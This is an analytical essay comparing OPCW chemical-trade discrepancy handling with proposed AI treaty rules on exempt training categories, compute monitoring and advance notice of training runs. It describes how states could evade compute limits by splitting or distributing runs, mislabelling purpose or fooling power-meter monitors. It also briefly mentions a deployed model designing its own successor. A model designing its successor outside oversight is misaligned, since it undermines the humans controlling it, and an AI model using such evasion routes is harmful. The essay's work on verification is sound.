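Ordinary mistakes cause many discrepancies. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists typing errors, litres entered as kilograms, and kilograms entered as tonnes. Some countries read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes and others as fifteen hundred. Officials also name the wrong destination, such as a country the cargo only passed through. Goods may enter a free port without the responsible government knowing. Some companies never report their trade because they do not know they must,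 or because national law does not require it.

In other cases the figures disagree even though both governments have counted correctly. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares the cargo in one year and the importer in the next, which produces two discrepancies. Mixtures can produce more. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own register number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The total amounts are equal, but the comparison shows three discrepancies.

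National rules differ too. One country may require declarations of any mixture containing more than 10 per cent of a certain Schedule 2 chemical, while its trading partner uses the Convention's limit of 30 per cent. The first country then declares exports of 25.8 tonnes and the second declares imports of 21 tonnes, although both have followed the rules. Figures can also disagree when both countries apply the same threshold. If each counts only companies whose own trade exceeds one tonne, an importer that buys from several small suppliers reports a large purchase, while none of the suppliers reports a sale.

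Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, with a narrow exception for tiny medical samples of one toxin. Members declared 29 such transfers for 2023. Both sides had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving state had notified and declared the other. Advance notice probably helps, since the two governments have to identify the same shipment before it happens and it can't be overlooked in a yearly total. But 29 transfers of very dangerous chemicals are far easier to follow than half a million tonnes of industrial ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the close match is due to the notice.

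### How governments clear a discrepancy

Each year the OPCW sends every state concerned a letter listing the mismatches between its declarations and those of other states. The letter shows the two quantities side by side, with a blank where one government declared nothing. The OPCW does not say which government is wrong, and it usually doesn't know.

The handbook recommends eight steps, the first five of which are domestic. Officials compare the letter with their own declaration, look for patterns in earlier letters, recheck their addition, consult customs or licensing records, and ask the companies to check their records. They then contact the other government. If that doesn't resolve the discrepancy, they tell the OPCW and may look for traders who have not been reporting. Finally, they report the outcome and correct their declaration if necessary. This order is sensible because a government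 that searches its own records first is less likely to complain to another government about its own mistake.

Governments answer on a standard form, choosing a cause from a menu, giving the quantity it explains and, if needed, entering a new figure. Choosing a drafting error as the cause gives the OPCW permission to amend the declaration. If the cause is a shipment at the end of the year, the OPCW deducts the quantity from both years. If officials have checked everything and found no mistake, they can choose "not identified", which confirms their original figure. A government can therefore answer fully without admitting an error or accusing its partner of one.

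One of the OPCW's worked examples shows how the procedure can leave a gap unexplained. State A declares exports to State B of 55 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical and less than 30 tonnes of triethanolamine. State B declares imports of 20 tonnes of the first chemical and 32 tonnes of triethanolamine. The 35-tonne gap in the first chemical exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW writes to both states. State A then discovers that it had recorded 20 tonnes of triethanolamine as the other chemical. Its corrected exports are 35 and 31 tonnes, which leaves gaps of 15 tonnes and 1 tonne. Both are below the threshold, so they no longer count as a discrepancy, and the procedure does not require anyone to account for the remaining 15 tonnes.

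The OPCW's annual figures do not show how many trade discrepancies governments eventually resolve, and the 90-day target for answering the agency's other questions does not cover them. Officials do work on them together. The OPCW (2025) reports that ways of resolving them were a key topic at the November 2024 meeting of national authorities in The Hague, attended by 200 people from 128 states.

### How the OPCW protects industrial secrets

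Companies would probably resist these declarations if their competitors could read them. The OPCW's forms therefore have a confidentiality column next to the entries, where a government can mark a sensitive item without classifying the whole form. Symbols on the forms also show which items the OPCW will pass on to other members, so a government knows before it files what its rivals will see.

States either have an official representative deliver confidential declarations by hand or send them through the OPCW's encrypted system. By the end of 2024, people in 66 states, about a third of the membership, had registered to use the system. The OPCW has procedures for investigating suspected leaks, and a Confidentiality Commission settles disputes about such leaks.

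The rules for handling trade discrepancies are strict, even for chemicals used as cement additives. Each government sees only the discrepancies that involve it. Each discrepancy has its own code, and officials discussing it by email must use that code and leave out the other country's name. Some governments are not allowed to share company data with foreign officials. They can still help by giving a port of entry or an approximate date, or by asking their exporter to contact the buyer, who can then inform its own government.

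Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, and one of them asked the agency to keep its name highly protected. The OPCW's public report still lists that state only as "a State Party", even though all its weapons are gone.

This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking an accusation against a state's declaration. The public knows that 89 states had mismatches in 2023, but not which ones. If one of those states were falsely accused over its chemical imports, outsiders would depend on the OPCW, or on a government willing to release its own figures.

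### Has a mismatch ever led to an accusation?

The OPCW's account of the 2023 discrepancies mentions no accusation arising from them. In 2024 no member requested a challenge inspection, the procedure by which one state can demand an inspection of another. Neither the Stimson Center nor Rautenbach and Kumar describe a case in which a government publicly charged another with cheating because their trade figures disagreed. None of this proves that it has never happened. A government could have raised a mismatch in private, or in public in some other year. (The long dispute over Syria's declarations concerned its weapons programme, not routine trade.)

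Supporters of declarations could see this calm as evidence that routine handling works. A technical office contacts both governments at once, uses neutral language and gives them a list of innocent explanations. Someone has usually had a chance to find the missing shipment before a minister hears of the matter, if one ever does.

A sceptic would reply that nobody had any reason to exploit these figures. The two governments whose figures disagree are trading partners, and a government that accused the other would expose its own records to scrutiny. Hostile outsiders do not receive the data. A minister who wanted sanctions would struggle to interest the public in a disputed shipment of triethanolamine.

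The sceptic's account seems to explain more, since the procedure has never obviously been tested by a government that wanted to misuse a mismatch. But the figures are not minor in every sense, because thirty tonnes of phosgene, or a few kilograms of some Schedule 2 chemicals, would matter a great deal in the wrong hands. Mismatches are useless to an accuser partly because they are so common.

A mismatch alone is very weak evidence of cheating. If about 70 per cent of honest transfers above the threshold produce a mismatch, and every dishonest one does, then by Bayes' rule a mismatch multiplies the odds of cheating by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. An analyst who started with odds of one in a thousand would end up with about 1.4 in a thousand. Any government accused on that basis could point to the 88 others in the same position. A very large gap, or one that recurs every year without explanation,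 would be stronger evidence.

The number of discrepancies can also hide cheating. If a state diverted 50 tonnes and left a gap in the figures, that gap would be one discrepancy among hundreds, and the state could answer "not identified" when asked to explain it. The Convention can still work despite this because inspectors have other ways of finding a weapons programme and members have their own intelligence services.

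### What the comparison would mean for AI

Any lesson for AI is conjecture. Chip exports are the closest parallel to chemical trade, because the exporting and importing governments could each report the same shipment. Their totals would probably disagree for familiar reasons. The two governments might count a late December shipment in different years, chips pass through third countries, and one customs office might count complete servers where another counts the chips inside them. If states began comparing their totals, it would help to publish how often the figures disagree for innocent reasons, before anyone had a motive to present a mismatch as proof of smuggling.

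A training run is like production inside the British plant, because no foreign buyer files a second report. For that production, the OPCW relies on the owner's declaration and rare inspections. A discrepancy in a training run would therefore come to light through an inspection, a power meter or a rival's intelligence service that had chosen to look.

Discrepancies over AI chips would also be more politically charged. If American and Chinese figures differed by 10,000 H100-equivalents, the gap would involve two competitors that already suspect each other, and equipment that both regard as vital. They could copy the OPCW's letters, codes and reply form within months, but they would find it much harder to treat the gap with the indifference that states show towards a missing shipment of triethanolamine.

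## Which AI activities could states agree in advance to treat as harmless?

Most chemists have nothing to declare under the chemical weapons treaty because its members agreed in advance which chemicals, and in what amounts, are exempt. An AI agreement would need similar categories of harmless activity. Otherwise, every hospital and university with a few AI chips would have to explain how it uses them. States could define these categories by the size of a computation, its purpose, its type or its location. No treaty does this yet, but MIRI's draft agreement uses all four criteria.

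### Small training runs

Under the draft, anyone may carry out a training run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without oversight. Larger runs need approval, and the ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup>. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, training a typical language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. So 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would train a small model, with one billion parameters, on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The EU's test for a general-purpose model starts at ten times as much computation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

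An outsider can often work out the maximum number of operations a site could have performed, even though they cannot count the operations in a run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A rival who knows that a laboratory has only a handful of chips therefore doesn't need to know how the laboratory uses them.

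An outsider cannot check whether a large site has stayed below the lower threshold. At full speed, Horinger would perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about two minutes, and no satellite could show whether the owner had stopped there. The label "small" is therefore believable for work on small hardware, but at a large data centre it is only the owner's promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sensibly proposes first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run, then verifying how the owners use the rest.

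Even honest developers will sometimes misjudge the size of a training run. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. With that margin, a laboratory that expected to use 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP could finish at 1.04 × 10<sup>22</sup>, just over the draft's threshold. Inspectors also can't tell what a model has learned from the size of its training run. Scher and colleagues would let them test models from the monitored range for dangerous abilities, but nobody would routinely test smaller models.

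### Medicine, driving and weather

Some harmless work needs more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the draft allows exceptions by purpose. The web version, *If Anyone Builds It*, lets two-thirds of the council approve exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the agency's head considers safe. An exception may allow a supervised run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or give a smaller run a presumption of approval.

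Scher and colleagues drop the two-thirds vote in their later report. Instead, the agreement's technical body grants the exceptions, and either the United States or China can veto them. This is simpler than getting ten of fifteen votes, but it lets each government block exceptions for the other's medical research, and a minister might be tempted to do so during a trade dispute.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, because the chips give off the same heat whether a model is learning to read X-rays or to write software. An inspector with access to the code and training data could learn much more, but a declared purpose describes only what the developer wants the model for, and the model may be able to do other things. A driving model trained on camera images probably can't do much else, but a medical model that reads and writes ordinary language may have many other uses.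 A developer could therefore present a general model as a medical one without lying outright.

Exempting training done for safety evaluations raises a different problem. Testing a finished model takes only inference, so the exemption would presumably cover work such as training a model further to find out how dangerous it could become, which leaves the laboratory with a dangerous model if the experiment succeeds.

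Weather forecasting is not on the draft's list, but an exception could cover it. A traditional forecast does not train a model, but it may use the same chips as AI training, and a monitor might mistake it for training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter that detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. However, a weather simulation whose power use rose and fell like that of training would also set off the meter, and the forecaster would then have to prove that the declared purpose was true.

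### Inference only

A government could instead promise that a site will only run finished models. Inspectors can test this promise fairly well if they can attach a sensor to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip, across 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models new to their software.

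Kimpson trained the monitoring software only on recordings of permitted work, and it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained model training. This suits a benign category, since inspectors don't need to anticipate every forbidden activity. But they would have to supervise the recording closely, because if the operator trained a model during it, the software could later miss training without any sign of a fault.

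States could also make the promise harder to break. Training with the methods of 2025 requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that a site with slow cables could serve customers but not train large models. New training methods might weaken this safeguard.

An activity labelled "inference only" could involve a finished model answering customers or designing its own successor. Scher and colleagues concede that checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved greatly since, so states could not simply copy that judgement into a treaty.

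### Monitored sites

States could define a category of harmless work by location, covering work done where inspectors can check it. Inspectors might use cameras, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining the building during construction for hidden rooms that could hold more chips. They could see far more than any satellite. The owner could also switch between computing jobs during the day without declaring each one, which suits a commercial data centre with thousands of customers.

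However, the label means little if inspectors have limited access. The draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies. No government would accept full access to these sites, but they worry rivals most, and a state that cheats would want to do its forbidden work there. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about a group of chips, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, but an intelligence agency would probably resist that as strongly as it would resist inspection.

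### Four cases that cross the boundaries

Much current AI work fits more than one of these descriptions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker scores its answers, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers may take most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70 to over 90 per cent of the time in each training step, though its own measurements were 49 and 58 per cent. The model produces these answers with the same software that serves customers, so an inspector checking at a random moment would often see only inference.

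The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but it does not specify whether the computation used to generate answers counts towards the FLOP total. Suppose a laboratory spends 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP on changing parameters and 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> on generating answers. The total is almost five times the lower threshold, but the run falls below the threshold if only the parameter changes count. The EU's rules for companies suggest using the higher figure, since the European Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU method and includes even the computation on the 32 chips that ran a separate model to score the answers. A treaty could adopt the same practice. Inspectors would still struggle to check the total, and Kimpson's recordings of training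 did not include reinforcement learning.

Training data can cause a similar problem after a declaration is made. Suppose a company's model answers customers' questions in March, and in June the company decides to train a new model on the best answers. The March declaration of "inference only" was true when the company made it. Under the EU rules, a developer that trains on private, machine-made data must count the computation used to generate it, including the samples it discarded. Machine-made data that anyone can obtain does not count, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. An AI treaty could add the March computation to the new model's total without treating the March declaration as false, so that a routine business decision would not create a violation retroactively.

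A medical model built on a general one is also hard to treat as harmless, because it probably keeps most of the general model's other abilities. A hospital might train a general language model further on patients' records (fine-tuning) to improve its medical knowledge. The draft sets a stricter limit for such additional training, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and applies it to any model that existed before the agreement.

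The EU's rule instead determines when the hospital becomes legally responsible for the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the usual test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original computation. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, a third is about 13 times the draft's limit. A rule that works well for assigning responsibility could therefore be far too loose for a ban. States could reasonably exempt a small amount of extra medical training on a model they already permit, but the medical label should not make an otherwise banned model acceptable.

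Finally, many small runs can add up to a large one. If a laboratory trained the same model 50 times, using 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each time, every run would be below the draft's lower threshold, but the total would be 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. *If Anyone Builds It* sets limits for each run but has no rule for adding successive runs together. For its most powerful class of models, the EU counts cumulative computation, including the computation used to produce any models that the developer has merged. That seems the better approach, but it requires a history of each model, which a hospital that downloads a free model may not have.

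Someone could also spread a single training run over many small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft originally made this possible by exempting groups with no more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI has now added a limit on the memory of exempt groups. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and requires five times as many sites. The change also ends the exemption for some owners.

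### How troop exercises became a cover

European governments have long experience with treating some military activities as harmless, even though a state can abuse the category. The current version of the Vienna Document, from 2011, sets rules on military openness for members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds. If the exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the state must also invite observers. The rules treat smaller exercises as harmless because of their size, but whether an activity counts as an "exercise" at all depends on its purpose.

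The rules make an exception for snap exercises, which commanders spring on their own troops to test their readiness. The state must give notice only when the exercise begins, and must invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. Some such exception is necessary, since an army can't test its response to a surprise after six weeks of public notice. But it also lets a government move a large force without warning. On 26 February 2014, Vladimir Putin ordered a snap readiness check involving about 150,000 troops. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea.

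In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad ("West"). They declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required observers. Western officials thought the true number was much higher, and Germany's defence minister spoke of more than 100,000. The gap was partly due to different ways of counting. The thresholds apply to troops in the same exercise under a single command, so Russia could treat simultaneous drills elsewhere as separate events, while its critics added them together. Belarus invited some foreign observers anyway, under conditions it set.

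Some of Russia's neighbours feared that Zapad would end in an attack, or that Russian troops would stay in Belarus. Neither happened, although Russia had probably understated the size of the exercise. A doubtful declaration can therefore conceal something fairly harmless, and a government that treated the declared figure of 12,700 troops as proof of an invasion plan would have been wrong.

By early 2022 Russia had gathered well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine and falsely described their movements as exercises. It held a joint exercise in Belarus from 10 to 20 February. Officials said the exercise was below the Vienna Document's thresholds, while NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. Ukraine used the document's procedure to demand an explanation of the build-up, but Russia did not give one. On the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that it would continue. Russia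 invaded Ukraine four days later, partly from Belarus.

Anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite images, and the United States warned publicly of an invasion. But the label gave governments that doubted the warnings a harmless explanation to consider, and it let Russia deny its intentions until the last moment.

An AI agreement could have each of these weaknesses. A state could declare a run just below a threshold, or split one project into several that it called separate. The counterpart of a snap exercise might be an exemption for urgent training, such as repairing a model that criminals had learned to misuse. Developers would have good reasons to ask for this exemption, but a rival would find it much harder to detect a false label on a training run than to photograph tanks.

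### Why the categories go out of date

A fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models each year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three a year. If that continued, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by about the middle of 2030. A run that nobody had to report would then produce a model that once took four times the draft's threshold for prohibited training. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft restricts research into more efficient training partly for this reason, but its drafters expect some progress to continue.

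Categories based on the type of computation can also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as developers get more out of inference and fine-tuning. Slower revision would not help, because the terms "training" and "inference" would no longer separate safe work from dangerous work.

Somebody therefore has to revise the categories quickly. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the web version, a majority of the council can approve the change, while in Scher and colleagues' report, either the United States or China can block it.

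Technical staff seem the right people to propose changes, since they would be testing new models and would notice when small runs began to produce strong ones. The veto is a bigger problem, because a fixed threshold permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient. A government that wants looser rules can therefore get them by refusing every revision. The parties could avoid this by agreeing at the start that the threshold will fall on a set schedule unless both governments vote to keep it. They would also need a rule protecting runs that began under the old limit, or a change could turn a declared, harmless project into a violation.

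### Wide or narrow categories

A wider category protects more innocent work but also gives cheats more cover. The MIRI draft's category is narrow. The European Commission's guidelines list eight models, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, to illustrate how much computation small models take. Each took between 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so its developer would have needed approval under the draft. Raising the lower threshold to 10<sup>24</sup> would exempt all eight, but it would also let anyone train a model a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1 without telling anybody.

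Narrow categories would be easier to accept if the consequences of falling outside one were mild. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a company that exceeds a threshold has to file a form. On a strict reading of the MIRI draft, a laboratory that exceeded the lower threshold through an ordinary estimating error could be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, and a government looking for a pretext could correctly cite the treaty in support.

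The safest category to agree on is probably work on hardware too small for a large training run, because outsiders can check it without trusting the owner. Larger sites used for harmless purposes could get faster approval and fewer visits, but they would still be inspected. If a run falls outside its category, the other side should first have to ask why, at least when the excess is within the margin of error agreed in advance.

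## What would notice of a large training run contain, and when would it be due?

Training runs outside the benign categories would need individual notices. Three texts set out in some detail what a developer or a state would have to report about a large run: MIRI's draft treaty, a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, and the EU's AI Act. Only the AI Act is in force, and it binds companies. The MIRI draft is the only one meant for states.

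### Before the run begins: the MIRI draft

Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a state must report any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to a new international agency before the run begins. The state files the report even if a company or university is doing the training. It must provide all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data.

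If the agency has not replied after 30 days, the run is approved. A state that wants a run to start on 1 March 2027 would therefore file by 30 January. But the agency can extend its review as often as it likes by announcing that it needs more time, and the state can only appeal against the delay. So the state can't promise its developers that they will start on 1 March.

A month's wait is long for a site like Horinger, which could finish the largest permitted run in an afternoon. It would matter little to a laboratory with 16 H100s, which would need two years for the same run.

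Engineers often adjust a training run during the run itself. The draft therefore has the agency approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the state reports any that the engineers make. It does not define "small" or explain what happens if the engineers need a change that nobody foresaw.

The agency keeps the reports confidential and shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation. This protects commercial secrets, but a Chinese analyst who noticed unusual activity at an American site could not find out whether the United States had declared it. If the notices are to prevent suspicion, the agency must at least be free to confirm that it has received notice of a run.

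### Every three months: the American proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful AI models and on the computers that could train them. Its authority to demand this information came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president question companies about industry's capacity to support national defence. BIS, the Commerce office that also handles American chemical declarations, sent companies a first compulsory survey in January 2024. That September, it published a proposal for regular reports in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024).

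A company would have had to report if it planned to carry out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations within six months, or to acquire a large computing cluster. A cluster counted as large if its machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second and its theoretical peak exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which is about 101,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger, with 81,000, would fall short. A cluster at the threshold could complete a reportable training run in under twelve days at full speed, which is presumably why BIS wanted to know about the cluster as well as the run.

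The proposal did not specify which number format companies should use to count operations. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a company with 60,000 of them could be above or below the threshold depending on how it counted. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by using the higher of the actual number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent.

Under the rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reports would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions about the planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, how the company protected them, and what its safety tests had found. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. BIS would have had no power to forbid the run, and its silence would not have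 signified approval or objection.

Fixed reporting dates are easy to remember but leave gaps. A company that decided on 16 April to start a training run in May would not have had to report it until 15 July, when the run might be over. Under a similar rule between states, a rival's satellites could easily detect a new building's first month of heavy use before any notice arrived.

The proposal's requirement for nil returns deserves copying. A company that had reported once would have had to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to say that it had nothing to report. If it sent nothing during that time, BIS would have known that it had missed a report. Without nil returns, a government that receives no notice can't tell whether its rival is idle, late or hiding something.

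President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, when the rule requiring quarterly reports was still a proposal, and BIS never put it into effect. A future president could presumably demand similar reports, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. Foreign governments would gain little from them, because the Act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

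### Two weeks after the company knows: the EU

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, as amended to July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

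That can be well before training starts. A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP already knows that it will pass the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, training takes so much planning that developers can know before they finish that they will pass it. But a company that begins a smaller run and extends it in the third month might still be on time if it sends its notice in the fourth.

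The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice is mostly its FLOP total. The developer may also argue in the notice that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Article 52 does not require the start date, the site or the number of chips. Training can continue while the Commission decides. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative once it finds out.

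The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so outsiders eventually learn something, as they would not have from the American reports. The list may not cover every model, though, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A company that kept its strongest model in-house might argue that it had nothing to notify.

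| | MIRI draft | US proposal, 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Run of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | Model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total |
| Deadline | Before the run begins | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Two weeks after the company knows |
| Contents | All code, a FLOP estimate, access to data | Planned activity, then answers to questions | Proof that the model meets the condition |
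| Sender and recipient | State to international agency | Company to its own government | Company to European Commission |
| If the recipient is silent | Approved after 30 days | No effect | No effect |
| Status in December 2026 | Draft | Never in force | In force |

A state could not use one of these unchanged as a notice to a rival. MIRI's report would reveal far too much if it went to another government instead of an agency, since it includes the training code, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. The EU's would give the size of a run but not its place or date, which a rival's analysts need to make sense of what they see.

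### The rules of 2026 begin with release

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Companies take part voluntarily, and the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials later completed a framework for these previews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had not published it by October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it unclear which models it covered.

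None of this requires notice before training. A model can spend months in training and then in private use before the company is ready to show it to outsiders, so a preview comes too late to explain why a data centre is busy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same limitation because its main duties concern releases, internal use and serious incidents.

China's rules also apply to products. Since 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the service's algorithm. No Chinese rule appears to require notice of the training itself.

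An American proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would legally require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model. This would at least create a document when training starts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the text with approving comments. An assessment completed on the first day would give no advance warning, but a government could easily add a deadline a month earlier.

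### Anthropic's run in January

Amodei made the proposal in an essay that also contained something close to a notice. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The relevant paragraph, which *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full, moves the start "from November to January", a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and denied that any incident had prompted the decision.

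No law required Amodei to publish any of this, and competitors could read it. It also shows that a leading developer can publicly name the month of a large run, which many companies might have called impossible. As a notice, however, it leaves out nearly everything a foreign analyst would want: the day, the site, the number of chips, the expected FLOP and the length of the run. Even the month is uncertain, because "at least" six weeks could mean ten.

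The announcement of the new date also came after the original November date had passed. Outsiders apparently did not hear of the November run until Anthropic had decided against it. If the American quarterly rule had been in force, the company would have reported the November plan to BIS by 15 October at the latest, but it might not have had to report the change until 15 January, perhaps after training had begun.

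Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could check the announcement. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and moved the same chips to the next stage of their development, so that an ordinary gap in pretraining looked like restraint. Another replied that a false announcement would be egregious and that an employee would probably expose it. That seems a fair reason to trust a public promise from a company whose staff can talk to journalists, but a rival government would be unwise to depend on it.

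Analysts could not confirm the delay by looking for quiet data centres either. Anthropic did not stop its other research, and Lifland and colleagues modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The company's sites might therefore look as busy as ever in December, even though Amodei's statement was true.

### When does a training run start?

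Missile crews know when a launch begins, but AI developers could reasonably give several dates for the start of the same run.

Developers usually train smaller pilot models first, to test the data and settings and to predict how well the large model will perform. Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and uses 1 per cent of that for a pilot in January. The pilot alone, at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, reaches the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. If the laboratory reports only the main run in March, an inspector could call the pilot an undeclared run, even though the laboratory may have thought of it as preparation.

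The main run may then stop and start many times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Most were unexpected, and faulty hardware was a common cause. Engineers save copies of the model as they go and resume from the latest one, so they would call all of this a single run. If each restart counted as a new run, Meta would have had to send nearly nine notices a day. It is harder to decide whether a run is new when training goes badly and the engineers start again from scratch, because they are training a second model but on the same chips and for the same purpose.

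Reinforcement learning comes later still, sometimes months after pretraining. Under the MIRI draft it needs its own notice if it is large enough, while the EU counts it towards the model's total. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on pretraining, then decides to use another 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> crosses the EU's threshold, and the two weeks for notifying start on the day the company knew the total would cross it, long after training began. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most AI laws assumed that larger pretraining runs were the way to better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. If so, a notice that covers only pretraining could miss the stage that a rival cares about most.

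Plans also change for ordinary reasons, such as late chips, a power shortage or a better idea. A notice sent six months ahead will often be wrong, while one sent the day before will nearly always be right but give a rival no time to prepare. States also have to choose an event from which to count the notice period. The two main options are the decision to train and the first change to the model's parameters. The decision comes early but is recorded only in a company's emails and minutes. The first parameter change is timed in the computer's logs, but a state would have to give notice before it happened, counting back from the date it expects.

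### Iran and the nuclear notice rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to deal with both options. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to give the agency design information about a new nuclear plant before any nuclear material arrives. Code 3.1 of a technical supplement sets the exact deadline. In the original 1976 version, this was 180 days before the plant was due to receive material, so a state could spend years building a plant before it had to report it.

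After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by setting an earlier deadline, known as *modified Code 3.1*, which requires a state to supply the first design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises its construction. Iran accepted this rule in February 2003, some months after an opposition group exposed the enrichment plant the country was building at Natanz.

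In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the agency that it was suspending the modified version and returning to the 1976 version. The agency replied that Iran could not do this alone.

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused it of having hidden the plant for years. The plant, Fordow, was built into a mountain near Qom and designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Western intelligence services had been watching the site, and many officials believed Iran had disclosed it only because it knew about the surveillance.

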